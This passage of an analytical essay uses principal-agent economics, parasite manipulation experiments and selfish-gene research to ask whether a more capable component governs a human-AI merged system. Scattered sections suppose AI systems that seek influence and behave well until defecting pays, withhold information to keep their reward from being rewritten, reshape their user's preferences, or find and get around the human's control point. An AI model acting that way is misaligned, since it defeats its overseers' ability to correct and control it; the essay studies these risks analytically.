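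Changing what the agent does can also reverse the case for delegation. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the agent choose what to learn. If he has the right to decide, he finds out what would be best for himself and does that. If he has to persuade the principal, she will discount advice based on such one-sided research, which in some cases gives him a reason to learn things that are equally useful to both of them. She then does better by keeping the decision. In another model by Deimen and Szalay, one division of a firm honestly tells the other its conclusions, but not what it observed, and the other takes the advice at face value. The informed division gets its way whichever has formal authority. Similarly, when a principal with no information of her own faces a yes-or-no decision, any advice that is useful to her leads to the same outcome as letting the agent decide, and a more biased agent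 gets more bad projects accepted.

These results assume that the principal recognizes the adviser's bias and corrects for it. Ottaviani also considers an audience in which some people take the adviser's figures literally. If half of the clients are naive and the bias is 0.1, then in one equilibrium the adviser adds 0.2 to every figure. Sophisticated clients subtract 0.2 and learn the exact truth. Naive clients lose 0.04, four times as much as if they had let the adviser decide. An AI that advised millions of people would have a similarly mixed audience, and the people who corrected for its bias would have little reason to complain.

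### Agency rents

A principal has to pay an agent enough to make the job worth taking. An *agency rent* is whatever the agent gains beyond that because the principal cannot fully observe or replace him. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a gold miner whose employer cannot see how hard he works. He finds gold worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises his chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage he slacks, and his employer makes $1,000 on average. To get him to work hard, she has to promise him at least $100 for a large find, which raises her average profit to about $1,433. Because $100 is the smallest bonus that works, and hard work raises his chance of earning it by one third, the effort must cost him about $33. He collects about $67 on average, so about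 half of his pay is rent.

If the principal could watch the miner, she would pay him $33 to work hard and keep the rest herself. Competition also helps her, but a rival can't just offer to do the job for a smaller bonus, because he would then slack as well. Rivals might instead pay a fee for the job, or she might compare several miners on similar ground to see who was slacking. When an agent's advantage is that only he knows his costs, competing bids reduce his rent directly.

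An AI might take its rent in computing power, influence or latitude instead of money. Software is cheap to copy, so competition among AI agents could be fierce, which would keep rents low. But copies of the same model might coordinate easily, and an AI that had spent ten years learning to read one person's brain would have no close rivals.

### The dispute over smarter agents

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how people might gradually lose control to AI. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, and much worse at goals that are hard to measure, such as helping Bob decide whether he should. Christiano expected that as AI took over more of society's work, measures of success would increasingly diverge from what people care about. Companies would still report profits, but would increasingly make them by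 manipulating their customers. He also thought that some systems might come to seek influence for its own sake, and would behave well until they could gain more by stopping.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) argues that the fear of smarter agents does not fit the large literature on agency. He finds it plausible that agents' rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of their work. If AI doubled what people could achieve, its rents might double as well, and people would still gain. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results and a lack of replacements, but they have not found that greater intelligence does. The rents in their models are typically modest, even though the models assume perfectly rational agents. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage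 the kingdom would be worse off with smarter ones.

Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, replied with examples of several child monarchs whose guardians or ministers overthrew them, including Edward V of England. In business, courts and competitors punish agents who abuse their position, so the economic literature mostly covers agents who can't abuse it much. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI, which his evidence doesn't address. This seems right, although the examples of monarchs are weaker evidence than they appear. As one commenter objected, adult rulers get deposed too, and only comparing the two rates would show whether the gap in wisdom makes a difference.

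A second commenter found what may be the weakest point in Hanson's case. If the principal and the agent are both perfectly rational, neither can be smarter than the other, so the models cannot show what happens as one becomes smarter. Only two papers seem to model a principal whose reasoning is more limited than the agent's. The models also nearly always assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, even if she can't see which one he takes. A much more intelligent AI might do something she had never thought of. An economist could model this, but would have to assume what the AI could do and what the human would overlook, and the disaster would follow almost directly from those assumptions.

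Hanson thinks this sort of complaint is too easy, since critics can accuse any theory of leaving out the case they care about. He thinks people who believe AI is radically different should have to argue for it. That is a fair rule of debate, but we can't take much reassurance from the existing research when so little of it covers principals who are less intelligent than their agents.

Christiano doesn't think his scenario requires unusual rents. AI systems could earn an ordinary surplus on each job and accumulate it until they had more influence than people did. Their later use of that influence would not count as an agency rent, because it would not be part of their pay for any job.

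Much of this exchange is about whether people would end up better off, which could happen even if they had less control. Hanson's young queen, for example, might grow very rich with brilliant ministers while deciding almost nothing herself. In Aghion and Tirole's model, suppose the principal learns the facts 10 percent of the time and expects the agent's favorite option to give her 80 percent of her best payoff, $B$. If the agent goes from knowing the facts 50 percent of the time to 90 percent, her expected payoff rises from $0.46B$ to $0.75B$, leaving aside the cost of investigating, and the share of decisions in which the agent's choice prevails rises from 45 to 81 percent.

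### Contracts with gaps

A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems face the same problem with reward functions, the scoring rules used to train an AI. Designers can't foresee everything, and some of what people value is very hard to measure. Rewarding what can be measured may make things worse. Economists have shown that it is sometimes better to weaken an agent's incentives on a measurable task so that he doesn't neglect the rest of the job. An AI companion that learned from its user's ratings might become very good at pleasing her and much worse at telling her things she doesn't want to hear.

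When a contract has a gap, someone still has to decide what to do, so the right to decide matters most in situations nobody foresaw. Among people, law and custom fill many gaps. For example, a builder knows not to knock down the neighbor's fence even if the contract doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can draw on such norms too.

People who find a gap can also renegotiate, but this gets difficult if the agent plans ahead. An AI that expected its human to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the original. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people may effectively have to compensate such a system for accepting the change, much as an employer pays a worker to accept new terms. They also propose a possible test of whether an AI shares its human's goals. If human intervention is worse for a badly aligned AI than for a well-aligned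 one, an AI's willingness to ask for human input is evidence that it is aligned.

Rauba and colleagues extend the theory to teams in which one AI supervises others. The supervisor doesn't see everything the others have read, can't interpret the numbers that encode what they have learned, and may see only part of their reasoning. If the agents' goals also diverge from the supervisor's, the system can fail to do what the supervisor wanted. Rauba and colleagues recommend monitoring and incentives of the kind that economists design for people. A person with an AI in her head would face the same obstacles, because a faster connection would not make the AI's inner workings easier to understand. Incentives may also be harder to design for an AI than for a miner, because the employer knows that the miner wants money, while the people who train an AI are often unsure what, if anything, it wants.

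### What a merged system might lack

In these models, the principal's preferences are fixed. An adviser can mislead his client about the right share to invest, but he can't change her preferences. Aghion and Tirole mention that a principal might bring her agent's interests closer to her own through recruitment and training. In a merged system, the AI could instead train its human to want different things.

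The models also assume that the terms can be enforced. The cap on the adviser's investments is effective because he can't exceed it, and the miner works for his bonus because he trusts his employer to pay it. Courts and reputations help enforce terms between people and firms, and they could do the same for the company that supplied an AI implant. But no court could easily observe what passed between the implant and the brain, and the person herself might not notice a breach.

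Finally, the principal can usually walk away. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, she can always choose no project and lose nothing. In a variant they consider, the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal can stop him afterward at a cost, $c$. She will do so only if she would lose more than $c$ from the project, so he can impose losses up to that amount without being stopped. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's advice can close the window, which makes $c$ close to zero. It would be much higher for someone who had relied on an AI implant for twenty years to remember names, follow arguments and find words, because giving up the AI would mean giving up those abilities.

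## Experiments on parasites that change their hosts' behavior

Some parasites live in a host's body, or leave chemicals there, and change what the host does by acting on its hormones, muscles or brain. They can do this without going through the host's judgment, unlike an agent in an economic model, who has to advise the principal or propose things she could refuse. Many of these parasites are far simpler than their hosts, which makes them a good test of the idea that the more capable part of a composite will govern it.

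*The Extended Phenotype*, a 1982 book by the biologist Richard Dawkins, provided the usual way of describing such cases. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, such as its color or the way it moves. Dawkins argued that a gene's effects can extend beyond the body that carries it to the behavior of another organism. If a parasite's gene makes the host act in a way that spreads the parasite, natural selection will favor that gene.

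A parasite's "goals" are the outcomes that selection has favored, much as a thermostat's goal comes from its designers. They aren't goals in the ordinary sense, since a virus can't want anything. Selection keeps the variants that spread best, so if burrowing hosts spread a virus better than climbing ones, selection would tend to produce a virus whose hosts burrowed.

### Manipulation, defense or illness

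According to *Behavioral Immunity in Insects*, a change in an infected animal's behavior may help the parasite, help both parasite and host, or be a "boring by-product" that helps neither. It may also be the host's own defense. An aphid with a wasp larva inside it will die, but *A Parasitoid of Aphids Manipulates Host Mummification Site* points out that its colony often consists of clones, so the aphid might protect its genetic copies by walking away.

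Starks (2026), in *Zombies without puppeteers*, argues that the common test of whether a parasite gains or loses from a change in its host's behavior is not enough to show that the parasite controls the host. He studies paper wasps that carry *Xenos vesparum*, a parasitic insect. Infected workers abandon their nests, gather in groups, survive the winter and later join other colonies, where the parasite can infect the young. This clearly benefits the parasite, but some healthy females also leave their nests, overwinter and turn up at other wasps' nests in spring, so the infection may only trigger something wasps can already do.

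Starks's students had put sterile nylon threads, two millimeters long, into the abdomens of healthy worker wasps to measure the burden of an immune response. Six of the 13 wasps with implants deserted their nests, compared with one of 13 that the students had only handled. This suggests that a piece of nylon can trigger desertion, the first stage of what looks like mind control by the parasite. But the experiment was small, some of its original data are missing, and Starks treats it as a source of hypotheses. It doesn't show that the real parasite works the same way.

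To show convincingly that a parasite manipulates its host, researchers need more than evidence that the parasite benefits from the host's behavior. They should identify something the parasite makes, remove it, and see whether the behavior stops. They should also check that other illnesses don't have the same effect. In *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018) criticize most studies of mechanism for reporting changes in the host's body without connecting them to the parasite. Removing something from the parasite while leaving the host alone is close to the intervention test for governing goals. Nylon has no goals, so if nylon in the parasite's place would produce the same behavior, the parasite's goals don't explain that behavior.

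### A virus gene and the height at which caterpillars die

Healthy gypsy moth caterpillars feed on leaves at night. By day they hide in the bark or climb down to the soil, where birds are less likely to find them. Caterpillars infected with a baculovirus, a DNA virus that attacks insects, instead climb to the treetops and die there. Their bodies liquefy and release millions of virus particles, which rain helps spread.

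Hoover, Grove and colleagues (2011), in *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*, suspected that a viral gene called *egt* causes infected caterpillars to die high up. The gene's enzyme inactivates the hormone that makes caterpillars molt. They tested six versions of the virus: two natural ones, two with a disrupted *egt* gene, and two with the gene put back after its removal. Each caterpillar lived in a tall plastic bottle with food at the bottom and a screen to climb on. Those with the natural viruses died high up, while those with the disrupted gene went back down and died at the bottom. Caterpillars infected with the restored viruses also died high up, so accidental damage to another part of the virus is unlikely to explain the difference.

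This experiment isolates the effect of one component about as cleanly as possible, but it doesn't show how the gene produces that effect. Han, van Houte and colleagues (2015), in *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*, repeated it with a related virus in beet armyworms. Caterpillars infected with virus lacking *egt* also died near the bottom, and nearly all of them were dead by 52 hours after infection, when those infected with virus carrying the gene began to climb. The gene might only keep the host alive long enough to climb. But in a separate survival test, caterpillars lived an average of 65 hours when the virus lacked the gene and 74 hours when it had the gene. The 65-hour average suggests that many of the first group were still alive at hour 52, so early death may not be the full explanation.

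Han and colleagues offer another explanation for the gypsy moth result. Gypsy moth caterpillars move down the tree to molt, so if *egt* blocks molting, an infected caterpillar may die high up because it never climbs down. In a third baculovirus, deleting *egt* does not change where the caterpillars die.

On any of these readings, the gene changes where some caterpillars die, but it needn't contain anything like an instruction to climb. The host's own habits may largely determine where it dies. In an earlier experiment that Han and colleagues describe, infected armyworms died at the top of a jar lit from above and at the bottom of one lit from below, apparently because they were heading for the light. The virus even seems to have taken *egt* from an ancestral host, according to *The Baculovirus Uses a Captured Host Phosphatase to Induce Enhanced Locomotory Activity*.

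Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Baculoviruses manipulate host lipid metabolism via adipokinetic hormone signaling*, found that infection raises the levels of hormones that release energy from a caterpillar's stored fat. When they suppressed these hormones, infected caterpillars died at lower heights. But suppressing them also slowed the virus's replication, so the caterpillars may have climbed less because the infection was milder.

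Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Behavioral Phenotypes and Transcriptomic Reprogramming in Lymantria dispar Larvae*, infected gypsy moth caterpillars with a baculovirus, a bacterium or a fungus and put them in columns 60 centimeters tall. Those with the virus climbed higher than healthy ones at every check from 24 to 72 hours. The bacterium produced only a slight rise at 72 hours, and the fungus a brief one at 48. This is evidence against the idea that illness in general makes caterpillars climb, although the infections may not have been equally severe. The virus accounted for more than a fifth of the genetic sequences in its hosts, compared with less than 4 percent for either the bacterium or the fungus.

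Interfering with the molting hormone is also not enough to make hosts climb. *Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts* (Masoudi, Joseph and Keyhani, 2024) describes a fungus that inactivates the same hormone and stops its hosts from molting, but doesn't seem to make them climb. The effect of *egt* must therefore depend on the rest of the virus, the host, or both.

### The jewel wasp and the zombie-ant fungus

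The jewel wasp stings a cockroach twice. The first sting paralyzes the cockroach's front legs for a few minutes, and the second goes through the neck into the head. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour and then cannot start walking on its own for three to seven days, according to *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion*. The wasp breaks off the cockroach's antennae, drinks from the stumps and pulls it by one stump to a nest. She lays an egg on its leg there, and the larva that hatches eats the cockroach alive.

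The venom impairs only some behaviors. Rana, Adams and Libersat (2023) explain in *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior* that stung cockroaches can still fly, swim and turn themselves over. Earlier researchers traced radioactive venom and found that about 80 percent of what enters the head goes into the brain proper, concentrated around the central complex, a region that helps control walking. Rana and colleagues recorded activity in this region while injecting 27 nanoliters of venom. Activity dropped for about ten minutes, rebounded for up to 25, then dropped again for the rest of the two-hour recording. Saline had no such effect. In cockroaches stung by a wasp, they also found less activity in the nerve cells that carry signals from the head toward the legs.

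Other researchers have reproduced part of this result without venom. According to *Parasitoid wasp venom manipulates host innate behavior via subtype-specific dopamine receptor activation*, injecting the anesthetic procaine into the central complex, a region of the cockroach's brain, is enough to reduce spontaneous walking. The wasp's advantage is that she can find the right place to inject. When experimenters removed a cockroach's brain beforehand, her sting often lasted at least ten times as long, apparently because she was searching for the missing brain.

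A wasp is not obviously simpler than a cockroach, so this case is little evidence about how differences in capability affect control. It does show that one animal can take control of another while leaving most of its abilities intact. The venom only takes away the cockroach's initiative, and the wasp then steers it by pulling. A person who kept all their skills but no longer started anything unprompted might be just as easy to lead.

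The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which infects carpenter ants, is a better example of a simple parasite. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) describes infected ants in a Thai rainforest. The ants came down from their nests in the canopy to low vegetation, where they bit into the veins on the undersides of leaves. Infected ants die still gripping the leaf, and a stalk later grows from the body and releases spores.

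Fredericksen and colleagues (2017) used electron microscopy and image-recognition software to build three-dimensional pictures of the fungus in infected ants at the time of the bite. Fungal cells had invaded the jaw muscles and joined into networks around the muscle fibers. The researchers found fungal cells throughout the body but none in the brain, and suggested that the fungus controls the ant from outside the brain. That may be right about the bite, but pictures can't show what the networks do, and a fungus could also affect the brain with chemicals made elsewhere in the body. *Multiomic interpretation of fungus-infected ant metabolomes during manipulated summit disease* reports that infected ants stray from their trails, move around more, communicate less with nestmates and have convulsions before they bite, which changes in the jaw muscles alone would hardly explain.

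### Toxoplasma and the fear of cats

The most famous case, and one of the most disputed, is *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats but can live in the brains and muscles of many other animals. Laboratory rats normally avoid corners that smell of cat urine. In experiments that Manuel Berdoy and colleagues reported in 2000, infected rats lost this aversion, and some were attracted to the smell.

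Ajai Vyas and others argued in 2007 that *Toxoplasma* infection reduces rats' fear of cats specifically. If so, illness is a poor explanation, since there is no obvious reason a sick rat would stop fearing cats in particular. House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011), in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways*, likewise report that infection doesn't change how rats respond to other predators' odors or how they perform on tests of anxiety, smell and social behavior. They also found that cat odor activates brain pathways involved in sexual arousal in infected rats.

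Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, got a very different result in mice. Their infected mice spent more time on the exposed arms of a raised maze and readily investigated an experimenter's hand. When the researchers put an anesthetized rat in the enclosure, healthy mice stayed in their hiding place, while infected mice were more willing to come out. Given a choice of odors, infected mice spent more time than healthy ones near fox and guinea pig odors but showed no particular attraction to bobcat odor.

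Mice with more parasite cysts in their brains generally behaved more abnormally. Boillat and colleagues tested whether the cause was proteins that the parasite exports into the host's cells. Mice infected with strains that couldn't export these proteins behaved more normally, but those strains also formed far fewer cysts. Mice infected with a strain that exported the proteins normally but formed few cysts behaved much like uninfected mice. The severity of the infection therefore seems to matter more than the proteins. Boillat and colleagues attribute the behavioral changes to widespread effects of inflammation in the brain.

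Mice can also stay unafraid after most of the parasites have gone, as Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013) report in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*. This suggests that the infection causes an early, lasting change, and that the parasite doesn't have to keep acting on the mouse's brain.

Defenders of the manipulation hypothesis have some good replies. The strongest evidence for a cat-specific effect comes from rats, but Boillat and colleagues used mice. A general loss of fear could still help the parasite, because a bold mouse is presumably easier for a cat to catch. A parasite eaten by a fox may also still spread, since *Toxoplasma* can pass between hosts other than cats when one eats another. However, Vyas (2015), in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association*, notes that the parasite reproduces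 sexually only in cats and needs them to reach plant-eating animals. Selection could also favor a parasite that causes the kind of inflammation that makes mice bold.

It would help to know whether cats catch more infected rodents, but *Toxoplasma gondii infection enhances the kairomonal valence of rat urine* notes that an experiment comparing how many infected and healthy rats predators kill would be ethically dubious. *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans* offers indirect evidence that infected rats are easier to trap. For now, *Toxoplasma* shows that a small parasite can greatly change a mammal's behavior, but it is weak evidence that the parasite's goals direct the change.

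Roughly 30 percent of people carry *Toxoplasma*, and researchers have linked it to schizophrenia and other disorders. But Sugden and colleagues (2016) tested 837 people from a representative birth cohort in Dunedin, New Zealand, and found little evidence that infection was associated with psychiatric disorders, poor impulse control, unusual personality or worse cognition. A study of women also found no significant link between infection and financial risk-taking. *Toxoplasma gondii as a Direct Cause of Reproductive Dysfunction*, a 2026 review, suggests that effects on risk-taking may differ by sex. In one experiment, infected men found the smell of cats more attractive than uninfected men did, and the reverse was true of women. Opposite effects could cancel out in an average, but many chance findings could be explained the same way. Cats rarely eat people, so there would have been little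 selection for the parasite to manipulate human behavior.

### The evidence across parasitic worms

*The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* (Hafer‐Hahmann, 2026) combined 207 studies of worms that reach their next host when it eats the current one, giving a better picture of how common manipulation is than a few striking cases can. Such a worm needs its host to survive until the worm is mature and then to be eaten by a predator. Hosts with mature worms behaved in ways that made them easier prey, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations. If the behavior follows a bell curve, the average host with mature worms is more vulnerable than about 76 percent of uninfected animals. For immature worms, the average effect was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

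The timing of the behavior change is useful evidence of manipulation, because a general illness wouldn't necessarily start exposing the host to predators just when the parasite is ready to move on. It isn't conclusive, since mature worms might also make their hosts sicker than immature ones do. Some hosts carry both mature and immature worms, whose interests conflict because a predator that eats the host helps the mature worms and kills the immature ones. These hosts behaved much like those with only mature worms. Worms that are ready to infect their next host seem to have more influence over their current one.

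The average is probably somewhat unreliable. Hafer‐Hahmann found strong signs that studies with the expected result were more likely to be published, and she adjusted for this as well as she could. Mature worms had an effect of 0.85 in animals that caught them naturally, but only 0.47 in animals that researchers had infected. One possible reason is that reckless animals are more likely to get infected. Researchers also tend to study dramatic cases, so unstudied parasites may well have weaker effects.

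### How hosts resist

Cockroaches do best if they prevent the sting. When threatened, they stand tall on their legs, hold the wasp off, bite her and kick her in the head. National Geographic reports that the biologist Kenneth Catania's team watched 55 fights, and adult cockroaches that defended themselves escaped 63 percent of the time. Young cockroaches have little chance, according to *How roaches fight off wasps that turn their victims into zombies* in Science News. After a successful sting, the cockroach doesn't fight back even when the wasp breaks its antennae. The venom's effects fade within about a week, but the larva begins to feed on the cockroach after about three days.

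Hosts also have immune defenses, and over many generations selection favors animals that are harmed less by their parasites. But parasites often have larger populations, shorter generations and higher mutation rates than their hosts, so biologists generally expect them to evolve faster. The hosts' generally greater abilities don't make up for this, because an animal can't use them to work out which hormone the parasite is affecting.

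The cockroach's experience is a reason for people considering a brain implant to settle, before the surgery, who can write to the brain. Once the implant is in place, it could alter the abilities they would need to notice and resist its influence.

### Access to a control point and general capability

A baculovirus has no nervous system and a genome of at most about 180,000 letters, yet one of its genes can affect where a caterpillar dies, even though the caterpillar has eyes, muscles and a brain. In this case, access to a control point matters more than general capability. So the AI's greater intelligence wouldn't by itself guarantee that it governed a merged system. A less capable human could govern the system if she held the right control point, and a fairly simple AI with access to the right part of a person's brain could govern some of her decisions.

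These parasites control only one or two of their hosts' decisions, though. Gypsy moth caterpillars behaved much the same until late in the infection whether or not the virus carried the gene *egt*, and the jewel wasp's venom leaves a cockroach able to do most of what it could before. The affected decisions can matter more than all the others, since one of them may kill the host, but these experiments don't suggest that a virus could control all of a caterpillar's behavior.

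Parasites also owe their access to evolution. *Ophiocordyceps* fungi have evolved alongside their ants for millions of years, and a given species typically manipulates only one species of ant. An individual fungus doesn't work out how to do this, and it couldn't revise its methods if its host started behaving in a new way. An AI with good access could be much more flexible than any parasite. It would begin without such a close fit to anyone's brain, but it could plan, and it could try something, observe the effect and adjust within minutes, then use what it had learned on other people.

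The interests of the human and the AI in a merged system might be closer than those of a caterpillar and the baculovirus infecting it. The virus spreads by killing the caterpillar, whereas an AI implant would usually need its user alive, just as inherited bacteria such as *Wolbachia* need their hosts to reproduce. The AI would then have a reason to keep her healthy, but not necessarily to let her choose what to do with her life.

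In a merged system, the human might be the simple part that steers a much more capable one, as the virus does with the caterpillar. For anyone who hopes the human can stay in charge, the most important difference is that an advanced AI might discover how its human influenced it and, if it had goals of its own, find a way around her. A caterpillar can't discover that a virus is interfering with its hormones, let alone repair the damage. The parasite experiments therefore show that a simple component can direct a capable one that is unable to look for the control point, but not that it would keep control over one that could find that point and change it.

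## Genetic evidence on selfish genes, cancer and their suppression

Like a parasite, a part of an organism's own body can benefit while harming the whole. A gene can get into more than its share of the offspring, and a cell can multiply until it kills the body. Most organisms still work well, so something must usually hold these parts back. *Suppression* is how the rest of a composite stops one component from pursuing its own ends in ways that harm the others.

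Most genes spread only by helping the organism reproduce. A *selfish genetic element* is a stretch of DNA that promotes its own transmission without helping the organism, and often harms it. Its "goal", like a virus's, is just the outcome that selection has favored. According to *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive*, conflict within an individual typically arises between elements with different patterns of inheritance, such as genes in the nucleus and genes in the mitochondria, which can make some plants' pollen sterile.

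### Meiotic drive

Animals have two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, separates the copies, so a gene on one copy normally has a 50% chance of reaching each offspring. Meiotic drive is any process that raises that chance.

The t-haplotype, a group of genes that occupies about a third of mouse chromosome 17, biases its own inheritance in males. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, describe how this works in a male with one t chromosome and one normal one. Early in sperm production, genes on the t chromosome make products that disrupt a tail-controlling protein in all the developing sperm. Later, the sperm that inherited the t chromosome make an altered form of that protein, which stays inside them and partly restores their swimming. Sperm with the normal chromosome lack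 the altered form and usually don't reach the egg first. Male carriers pass the t-haplotype to at least 90 percent of their offspring, and *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* puts the maximum at 99 percent. Females pass it to the usual half.

Segregation Distorter, a driver in fruit flies, kills rival sperm. Its main component is a faulty extra copy of a gene, which destroys sperm that carry a long run of repeated DNA called Responder. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, note that only chromosomes with more than 100 repeats are vulnerable. Chromosomes with Segregation Distorter lack a vulnerable Responder, so the sperm that carry them survive. In the researchers' crosses without a suppressor, almost all offspring inherited the driver.

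### How much harm a driver can do and still spread

In a population of constant size, each animal leaves two offspring on average. While a gene is rare, its carriers nearly always mate with noncarriers. An ordinary gene reaches half of a carrier's offspring, so one carrier leaves one carrier. A gene that reaches 95 percent of the offspring of both sexes leaves 1.9. If it also cuts the number of offspring by a fraction $c$, it spreads when

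$$1.9\,(1-c) > 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c < 1-\frac{1}{1.9} \approx 0.47$$

So the gene spreads unless it reduces the number of offspring its carriers have by more than about 47 percent. If the reduction is 30 percent, the gene becomes 1.33 times as common each generation and 17 times as common after ten. Even a gene inherited by every offspring could not spread if it reduced their number by more than half.

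Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, show that once a driver of this kind starts to spread, it continues until every animal has it. By then no competing versions of the gene remain, so driving no longer gives it an advantage, and the whole population is left with the harm it causes.

The t-haplotype faces a stricter limit because females pass it to only half their offspring. If males pass it to 95 percent of theirs and it reduces fitness equally in both sexes, it can spread only if that reduction is below about 31 percent. It also does more harm as it becomes common, because more mice inherit two copies, and these mice either die before birth or, if male, are sterile. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that litters are 40 percent smaller when both parents are carriers. The t-haplotype has probably existed for more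 than a million years, but no more than about 30 percent of the mice in a population carry it.

The t-haplotype may also affect how the whole mouse behaves. A male carrier sires only 11 percent of a litter if the female has also mated with a normal male, so the t-haplotype would benefit if carriers left crowded places, where females mate with more males. Runge and Lindholm (2021), in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, put equal numbers of carriers and noncarriers in outdoor enclosures that they could leave by swimming. Of the 24 mice that left, 16 were carriers. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and crowding had no clear effect on it, but an earlier field study had also found that carriers were more likely to leave. Leaving may also benefit the male, since he too loses offspring when his sperm have to compete.

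### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that a "parliament of genes" would usually suppress selfish genetic elements. A selfish element increases its own transmission but harms the organism, which makes nearly every other gene in it less likely to be passed on. Those genes gain nothing from the element's extra transmission, so selection favors any mutation among them that disables it. They also far outnumber selfish elements, so such a mutation should arise sooner or later.

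Scott and West turned this argument into a model in which selfish elements gain by distorting some trait, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. A suppressor imposes a burden of its own, for example by using energy, and it spreads if that burden is smaller than the harm it prevents. Suppressors therefore spread quickly against elements that do a lot of harm, while elements that do very little can persist. Selection also favors stronger versions of an element, because they reach more offspring, so selfish elements tend to become more harmful until a suppressor can spread.

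Suppression can still come late, because each new selfish element does damage until a matching suppressor arises. If a fraction $\theta$ of the genes would gain from distorting a trait, and distorting and suppressing mutations are equally likely per gene, the long-run average distortion is about $\theta/(1-\theta)$ of its full strength. Scott and West estimate that about 4 percent of the genes in human females would gain from a bias toward daughters, so the average distortion would be about 4 percent. It would be 42 percent if suppressing mutations were ten times rarer, and 100 percent if the mutations were equally likely but half of the genes stood to gain.

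The formula becomes unreliable as the two sides approach equal size, because several elements can then be active at once. Their sophistication also starts to matter. Elements that only a tailor-made suppressor can stop do more damage than the formula predicts, and cruder ones do less. Sophistication makes almost no difference when the genes that would gain are a small minority. This suggests that greater capability helps a component little if the rest of the composite heavily outnumbers it, but may help a great deal if the two sides are nearly equal in size.

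Sex-ratio distorters provide some evidence for the model. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* disables sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so that more than 80 percent of a male's offspring are daughters. This rarely happens in nature because another gene, *Nmy*, silences *Dox*. Scott and West report that populations of this species with stronger distortion tend to have stronger suppression too. Crosses between fly species can also expose distorters that nobody had noticed, since hybrids may inherit the distorter without its suppressor.

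Segregation Distorter falls outside the model, because it gains by killing sperm and doesn't need to distort any trait of the fly. Other genes still benefit from stopping it. Chang and colleagues tested 88 vulnerable strains of flies from North Carolina and found that 74 carried something that cut the driver's transmission below 90 percent. (The paper's abstract gives a lower count, 52 of 90.) Males with the driver averaged 225 offspring if they also had one strong suppressor, and 104 if they didn't. Suppression probably helps explain why fewer than 10 percent of the chromosomes in wild populations carry Segregation Distorter. Suppressors are also common in flies from Texas, where the driver is absent, so some may have existed before the driver appeared.

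The t-haplotype fits Leigh's argument poorly. Despite extensive surveys, biologists know of no clear suppressor of it, and Presgraves and colleagues say it is unclear why suppressors evolve against some drivers and not others. Evidently, suppression isn't guaranteed even when a large majority of genes would benefit from it and have had a million years to evolve it.

### Transposable elements and an extreme winner

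Transposable elements spread by copying themselves from one place in the genome to another. According to *Individual Genetic Heterogeneity*, 45 percent of the human genome comes from them. Many copies have decayed and can no longer move, and a few now have useful functions. Their share of the genome is therefore a poor measure of how much they influence what a person does.

A new transposable element can do serious damage. Within the past hundred years, the P-element entered the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from another species and spread throughout its new host species. When males with the element mate with females without it, the offspring can be sterile or have high mutation rates, as *Levels of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans* describes.

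Cells restrain such elements with small RNAs, short molecules whose sequence matches part of the element. These RNAs attach to the messages the element produces, and the cell then destroys the messages or shuts the element down. *Nmy* is an altered copy of *Dox*, and its small RNAs match *Dox* closely enough to silence it. The cell can recognize an element from a piece of its sequence, whatever the element does. But this defense may have limited capacity, and Presgraves and colleagues suggest that silencing drivers could leave less of the machinery available for transposable elements.

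The PSR chromosome of the small wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* is among the most extreme selfish genetic elements known. It is an extra chromosome that the wasp can live without, and it is passed on through sperm. In this species, fertilized eggs normally become females and unfertilized eggs become males. When a sperm carrying PSR fertilizes an egg, PSR causes the loss of all the father's other chromosomes. The egg then develops into a male that carries PSR and passes it on in the same way. Destroying the father's other chromosomes doesn't stop PSR from spreading, because the mother supplies a new set every generation. The only obvious limit on its spread is that it produces males, which need females to mate with.

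### Cancer

The cells of a body descend from one fertilized egg and have nearly the same genes, so they start with much less genetic conflict than unrelated partners would. But cells mutate as they divide. A mutant that divides faster or survives longer leaves more descendants in the body, and these can acquire further mutations that help them spread. Selection among cells favors those that leave more descendants in the short term, even if the resulting tumor will die with the body.

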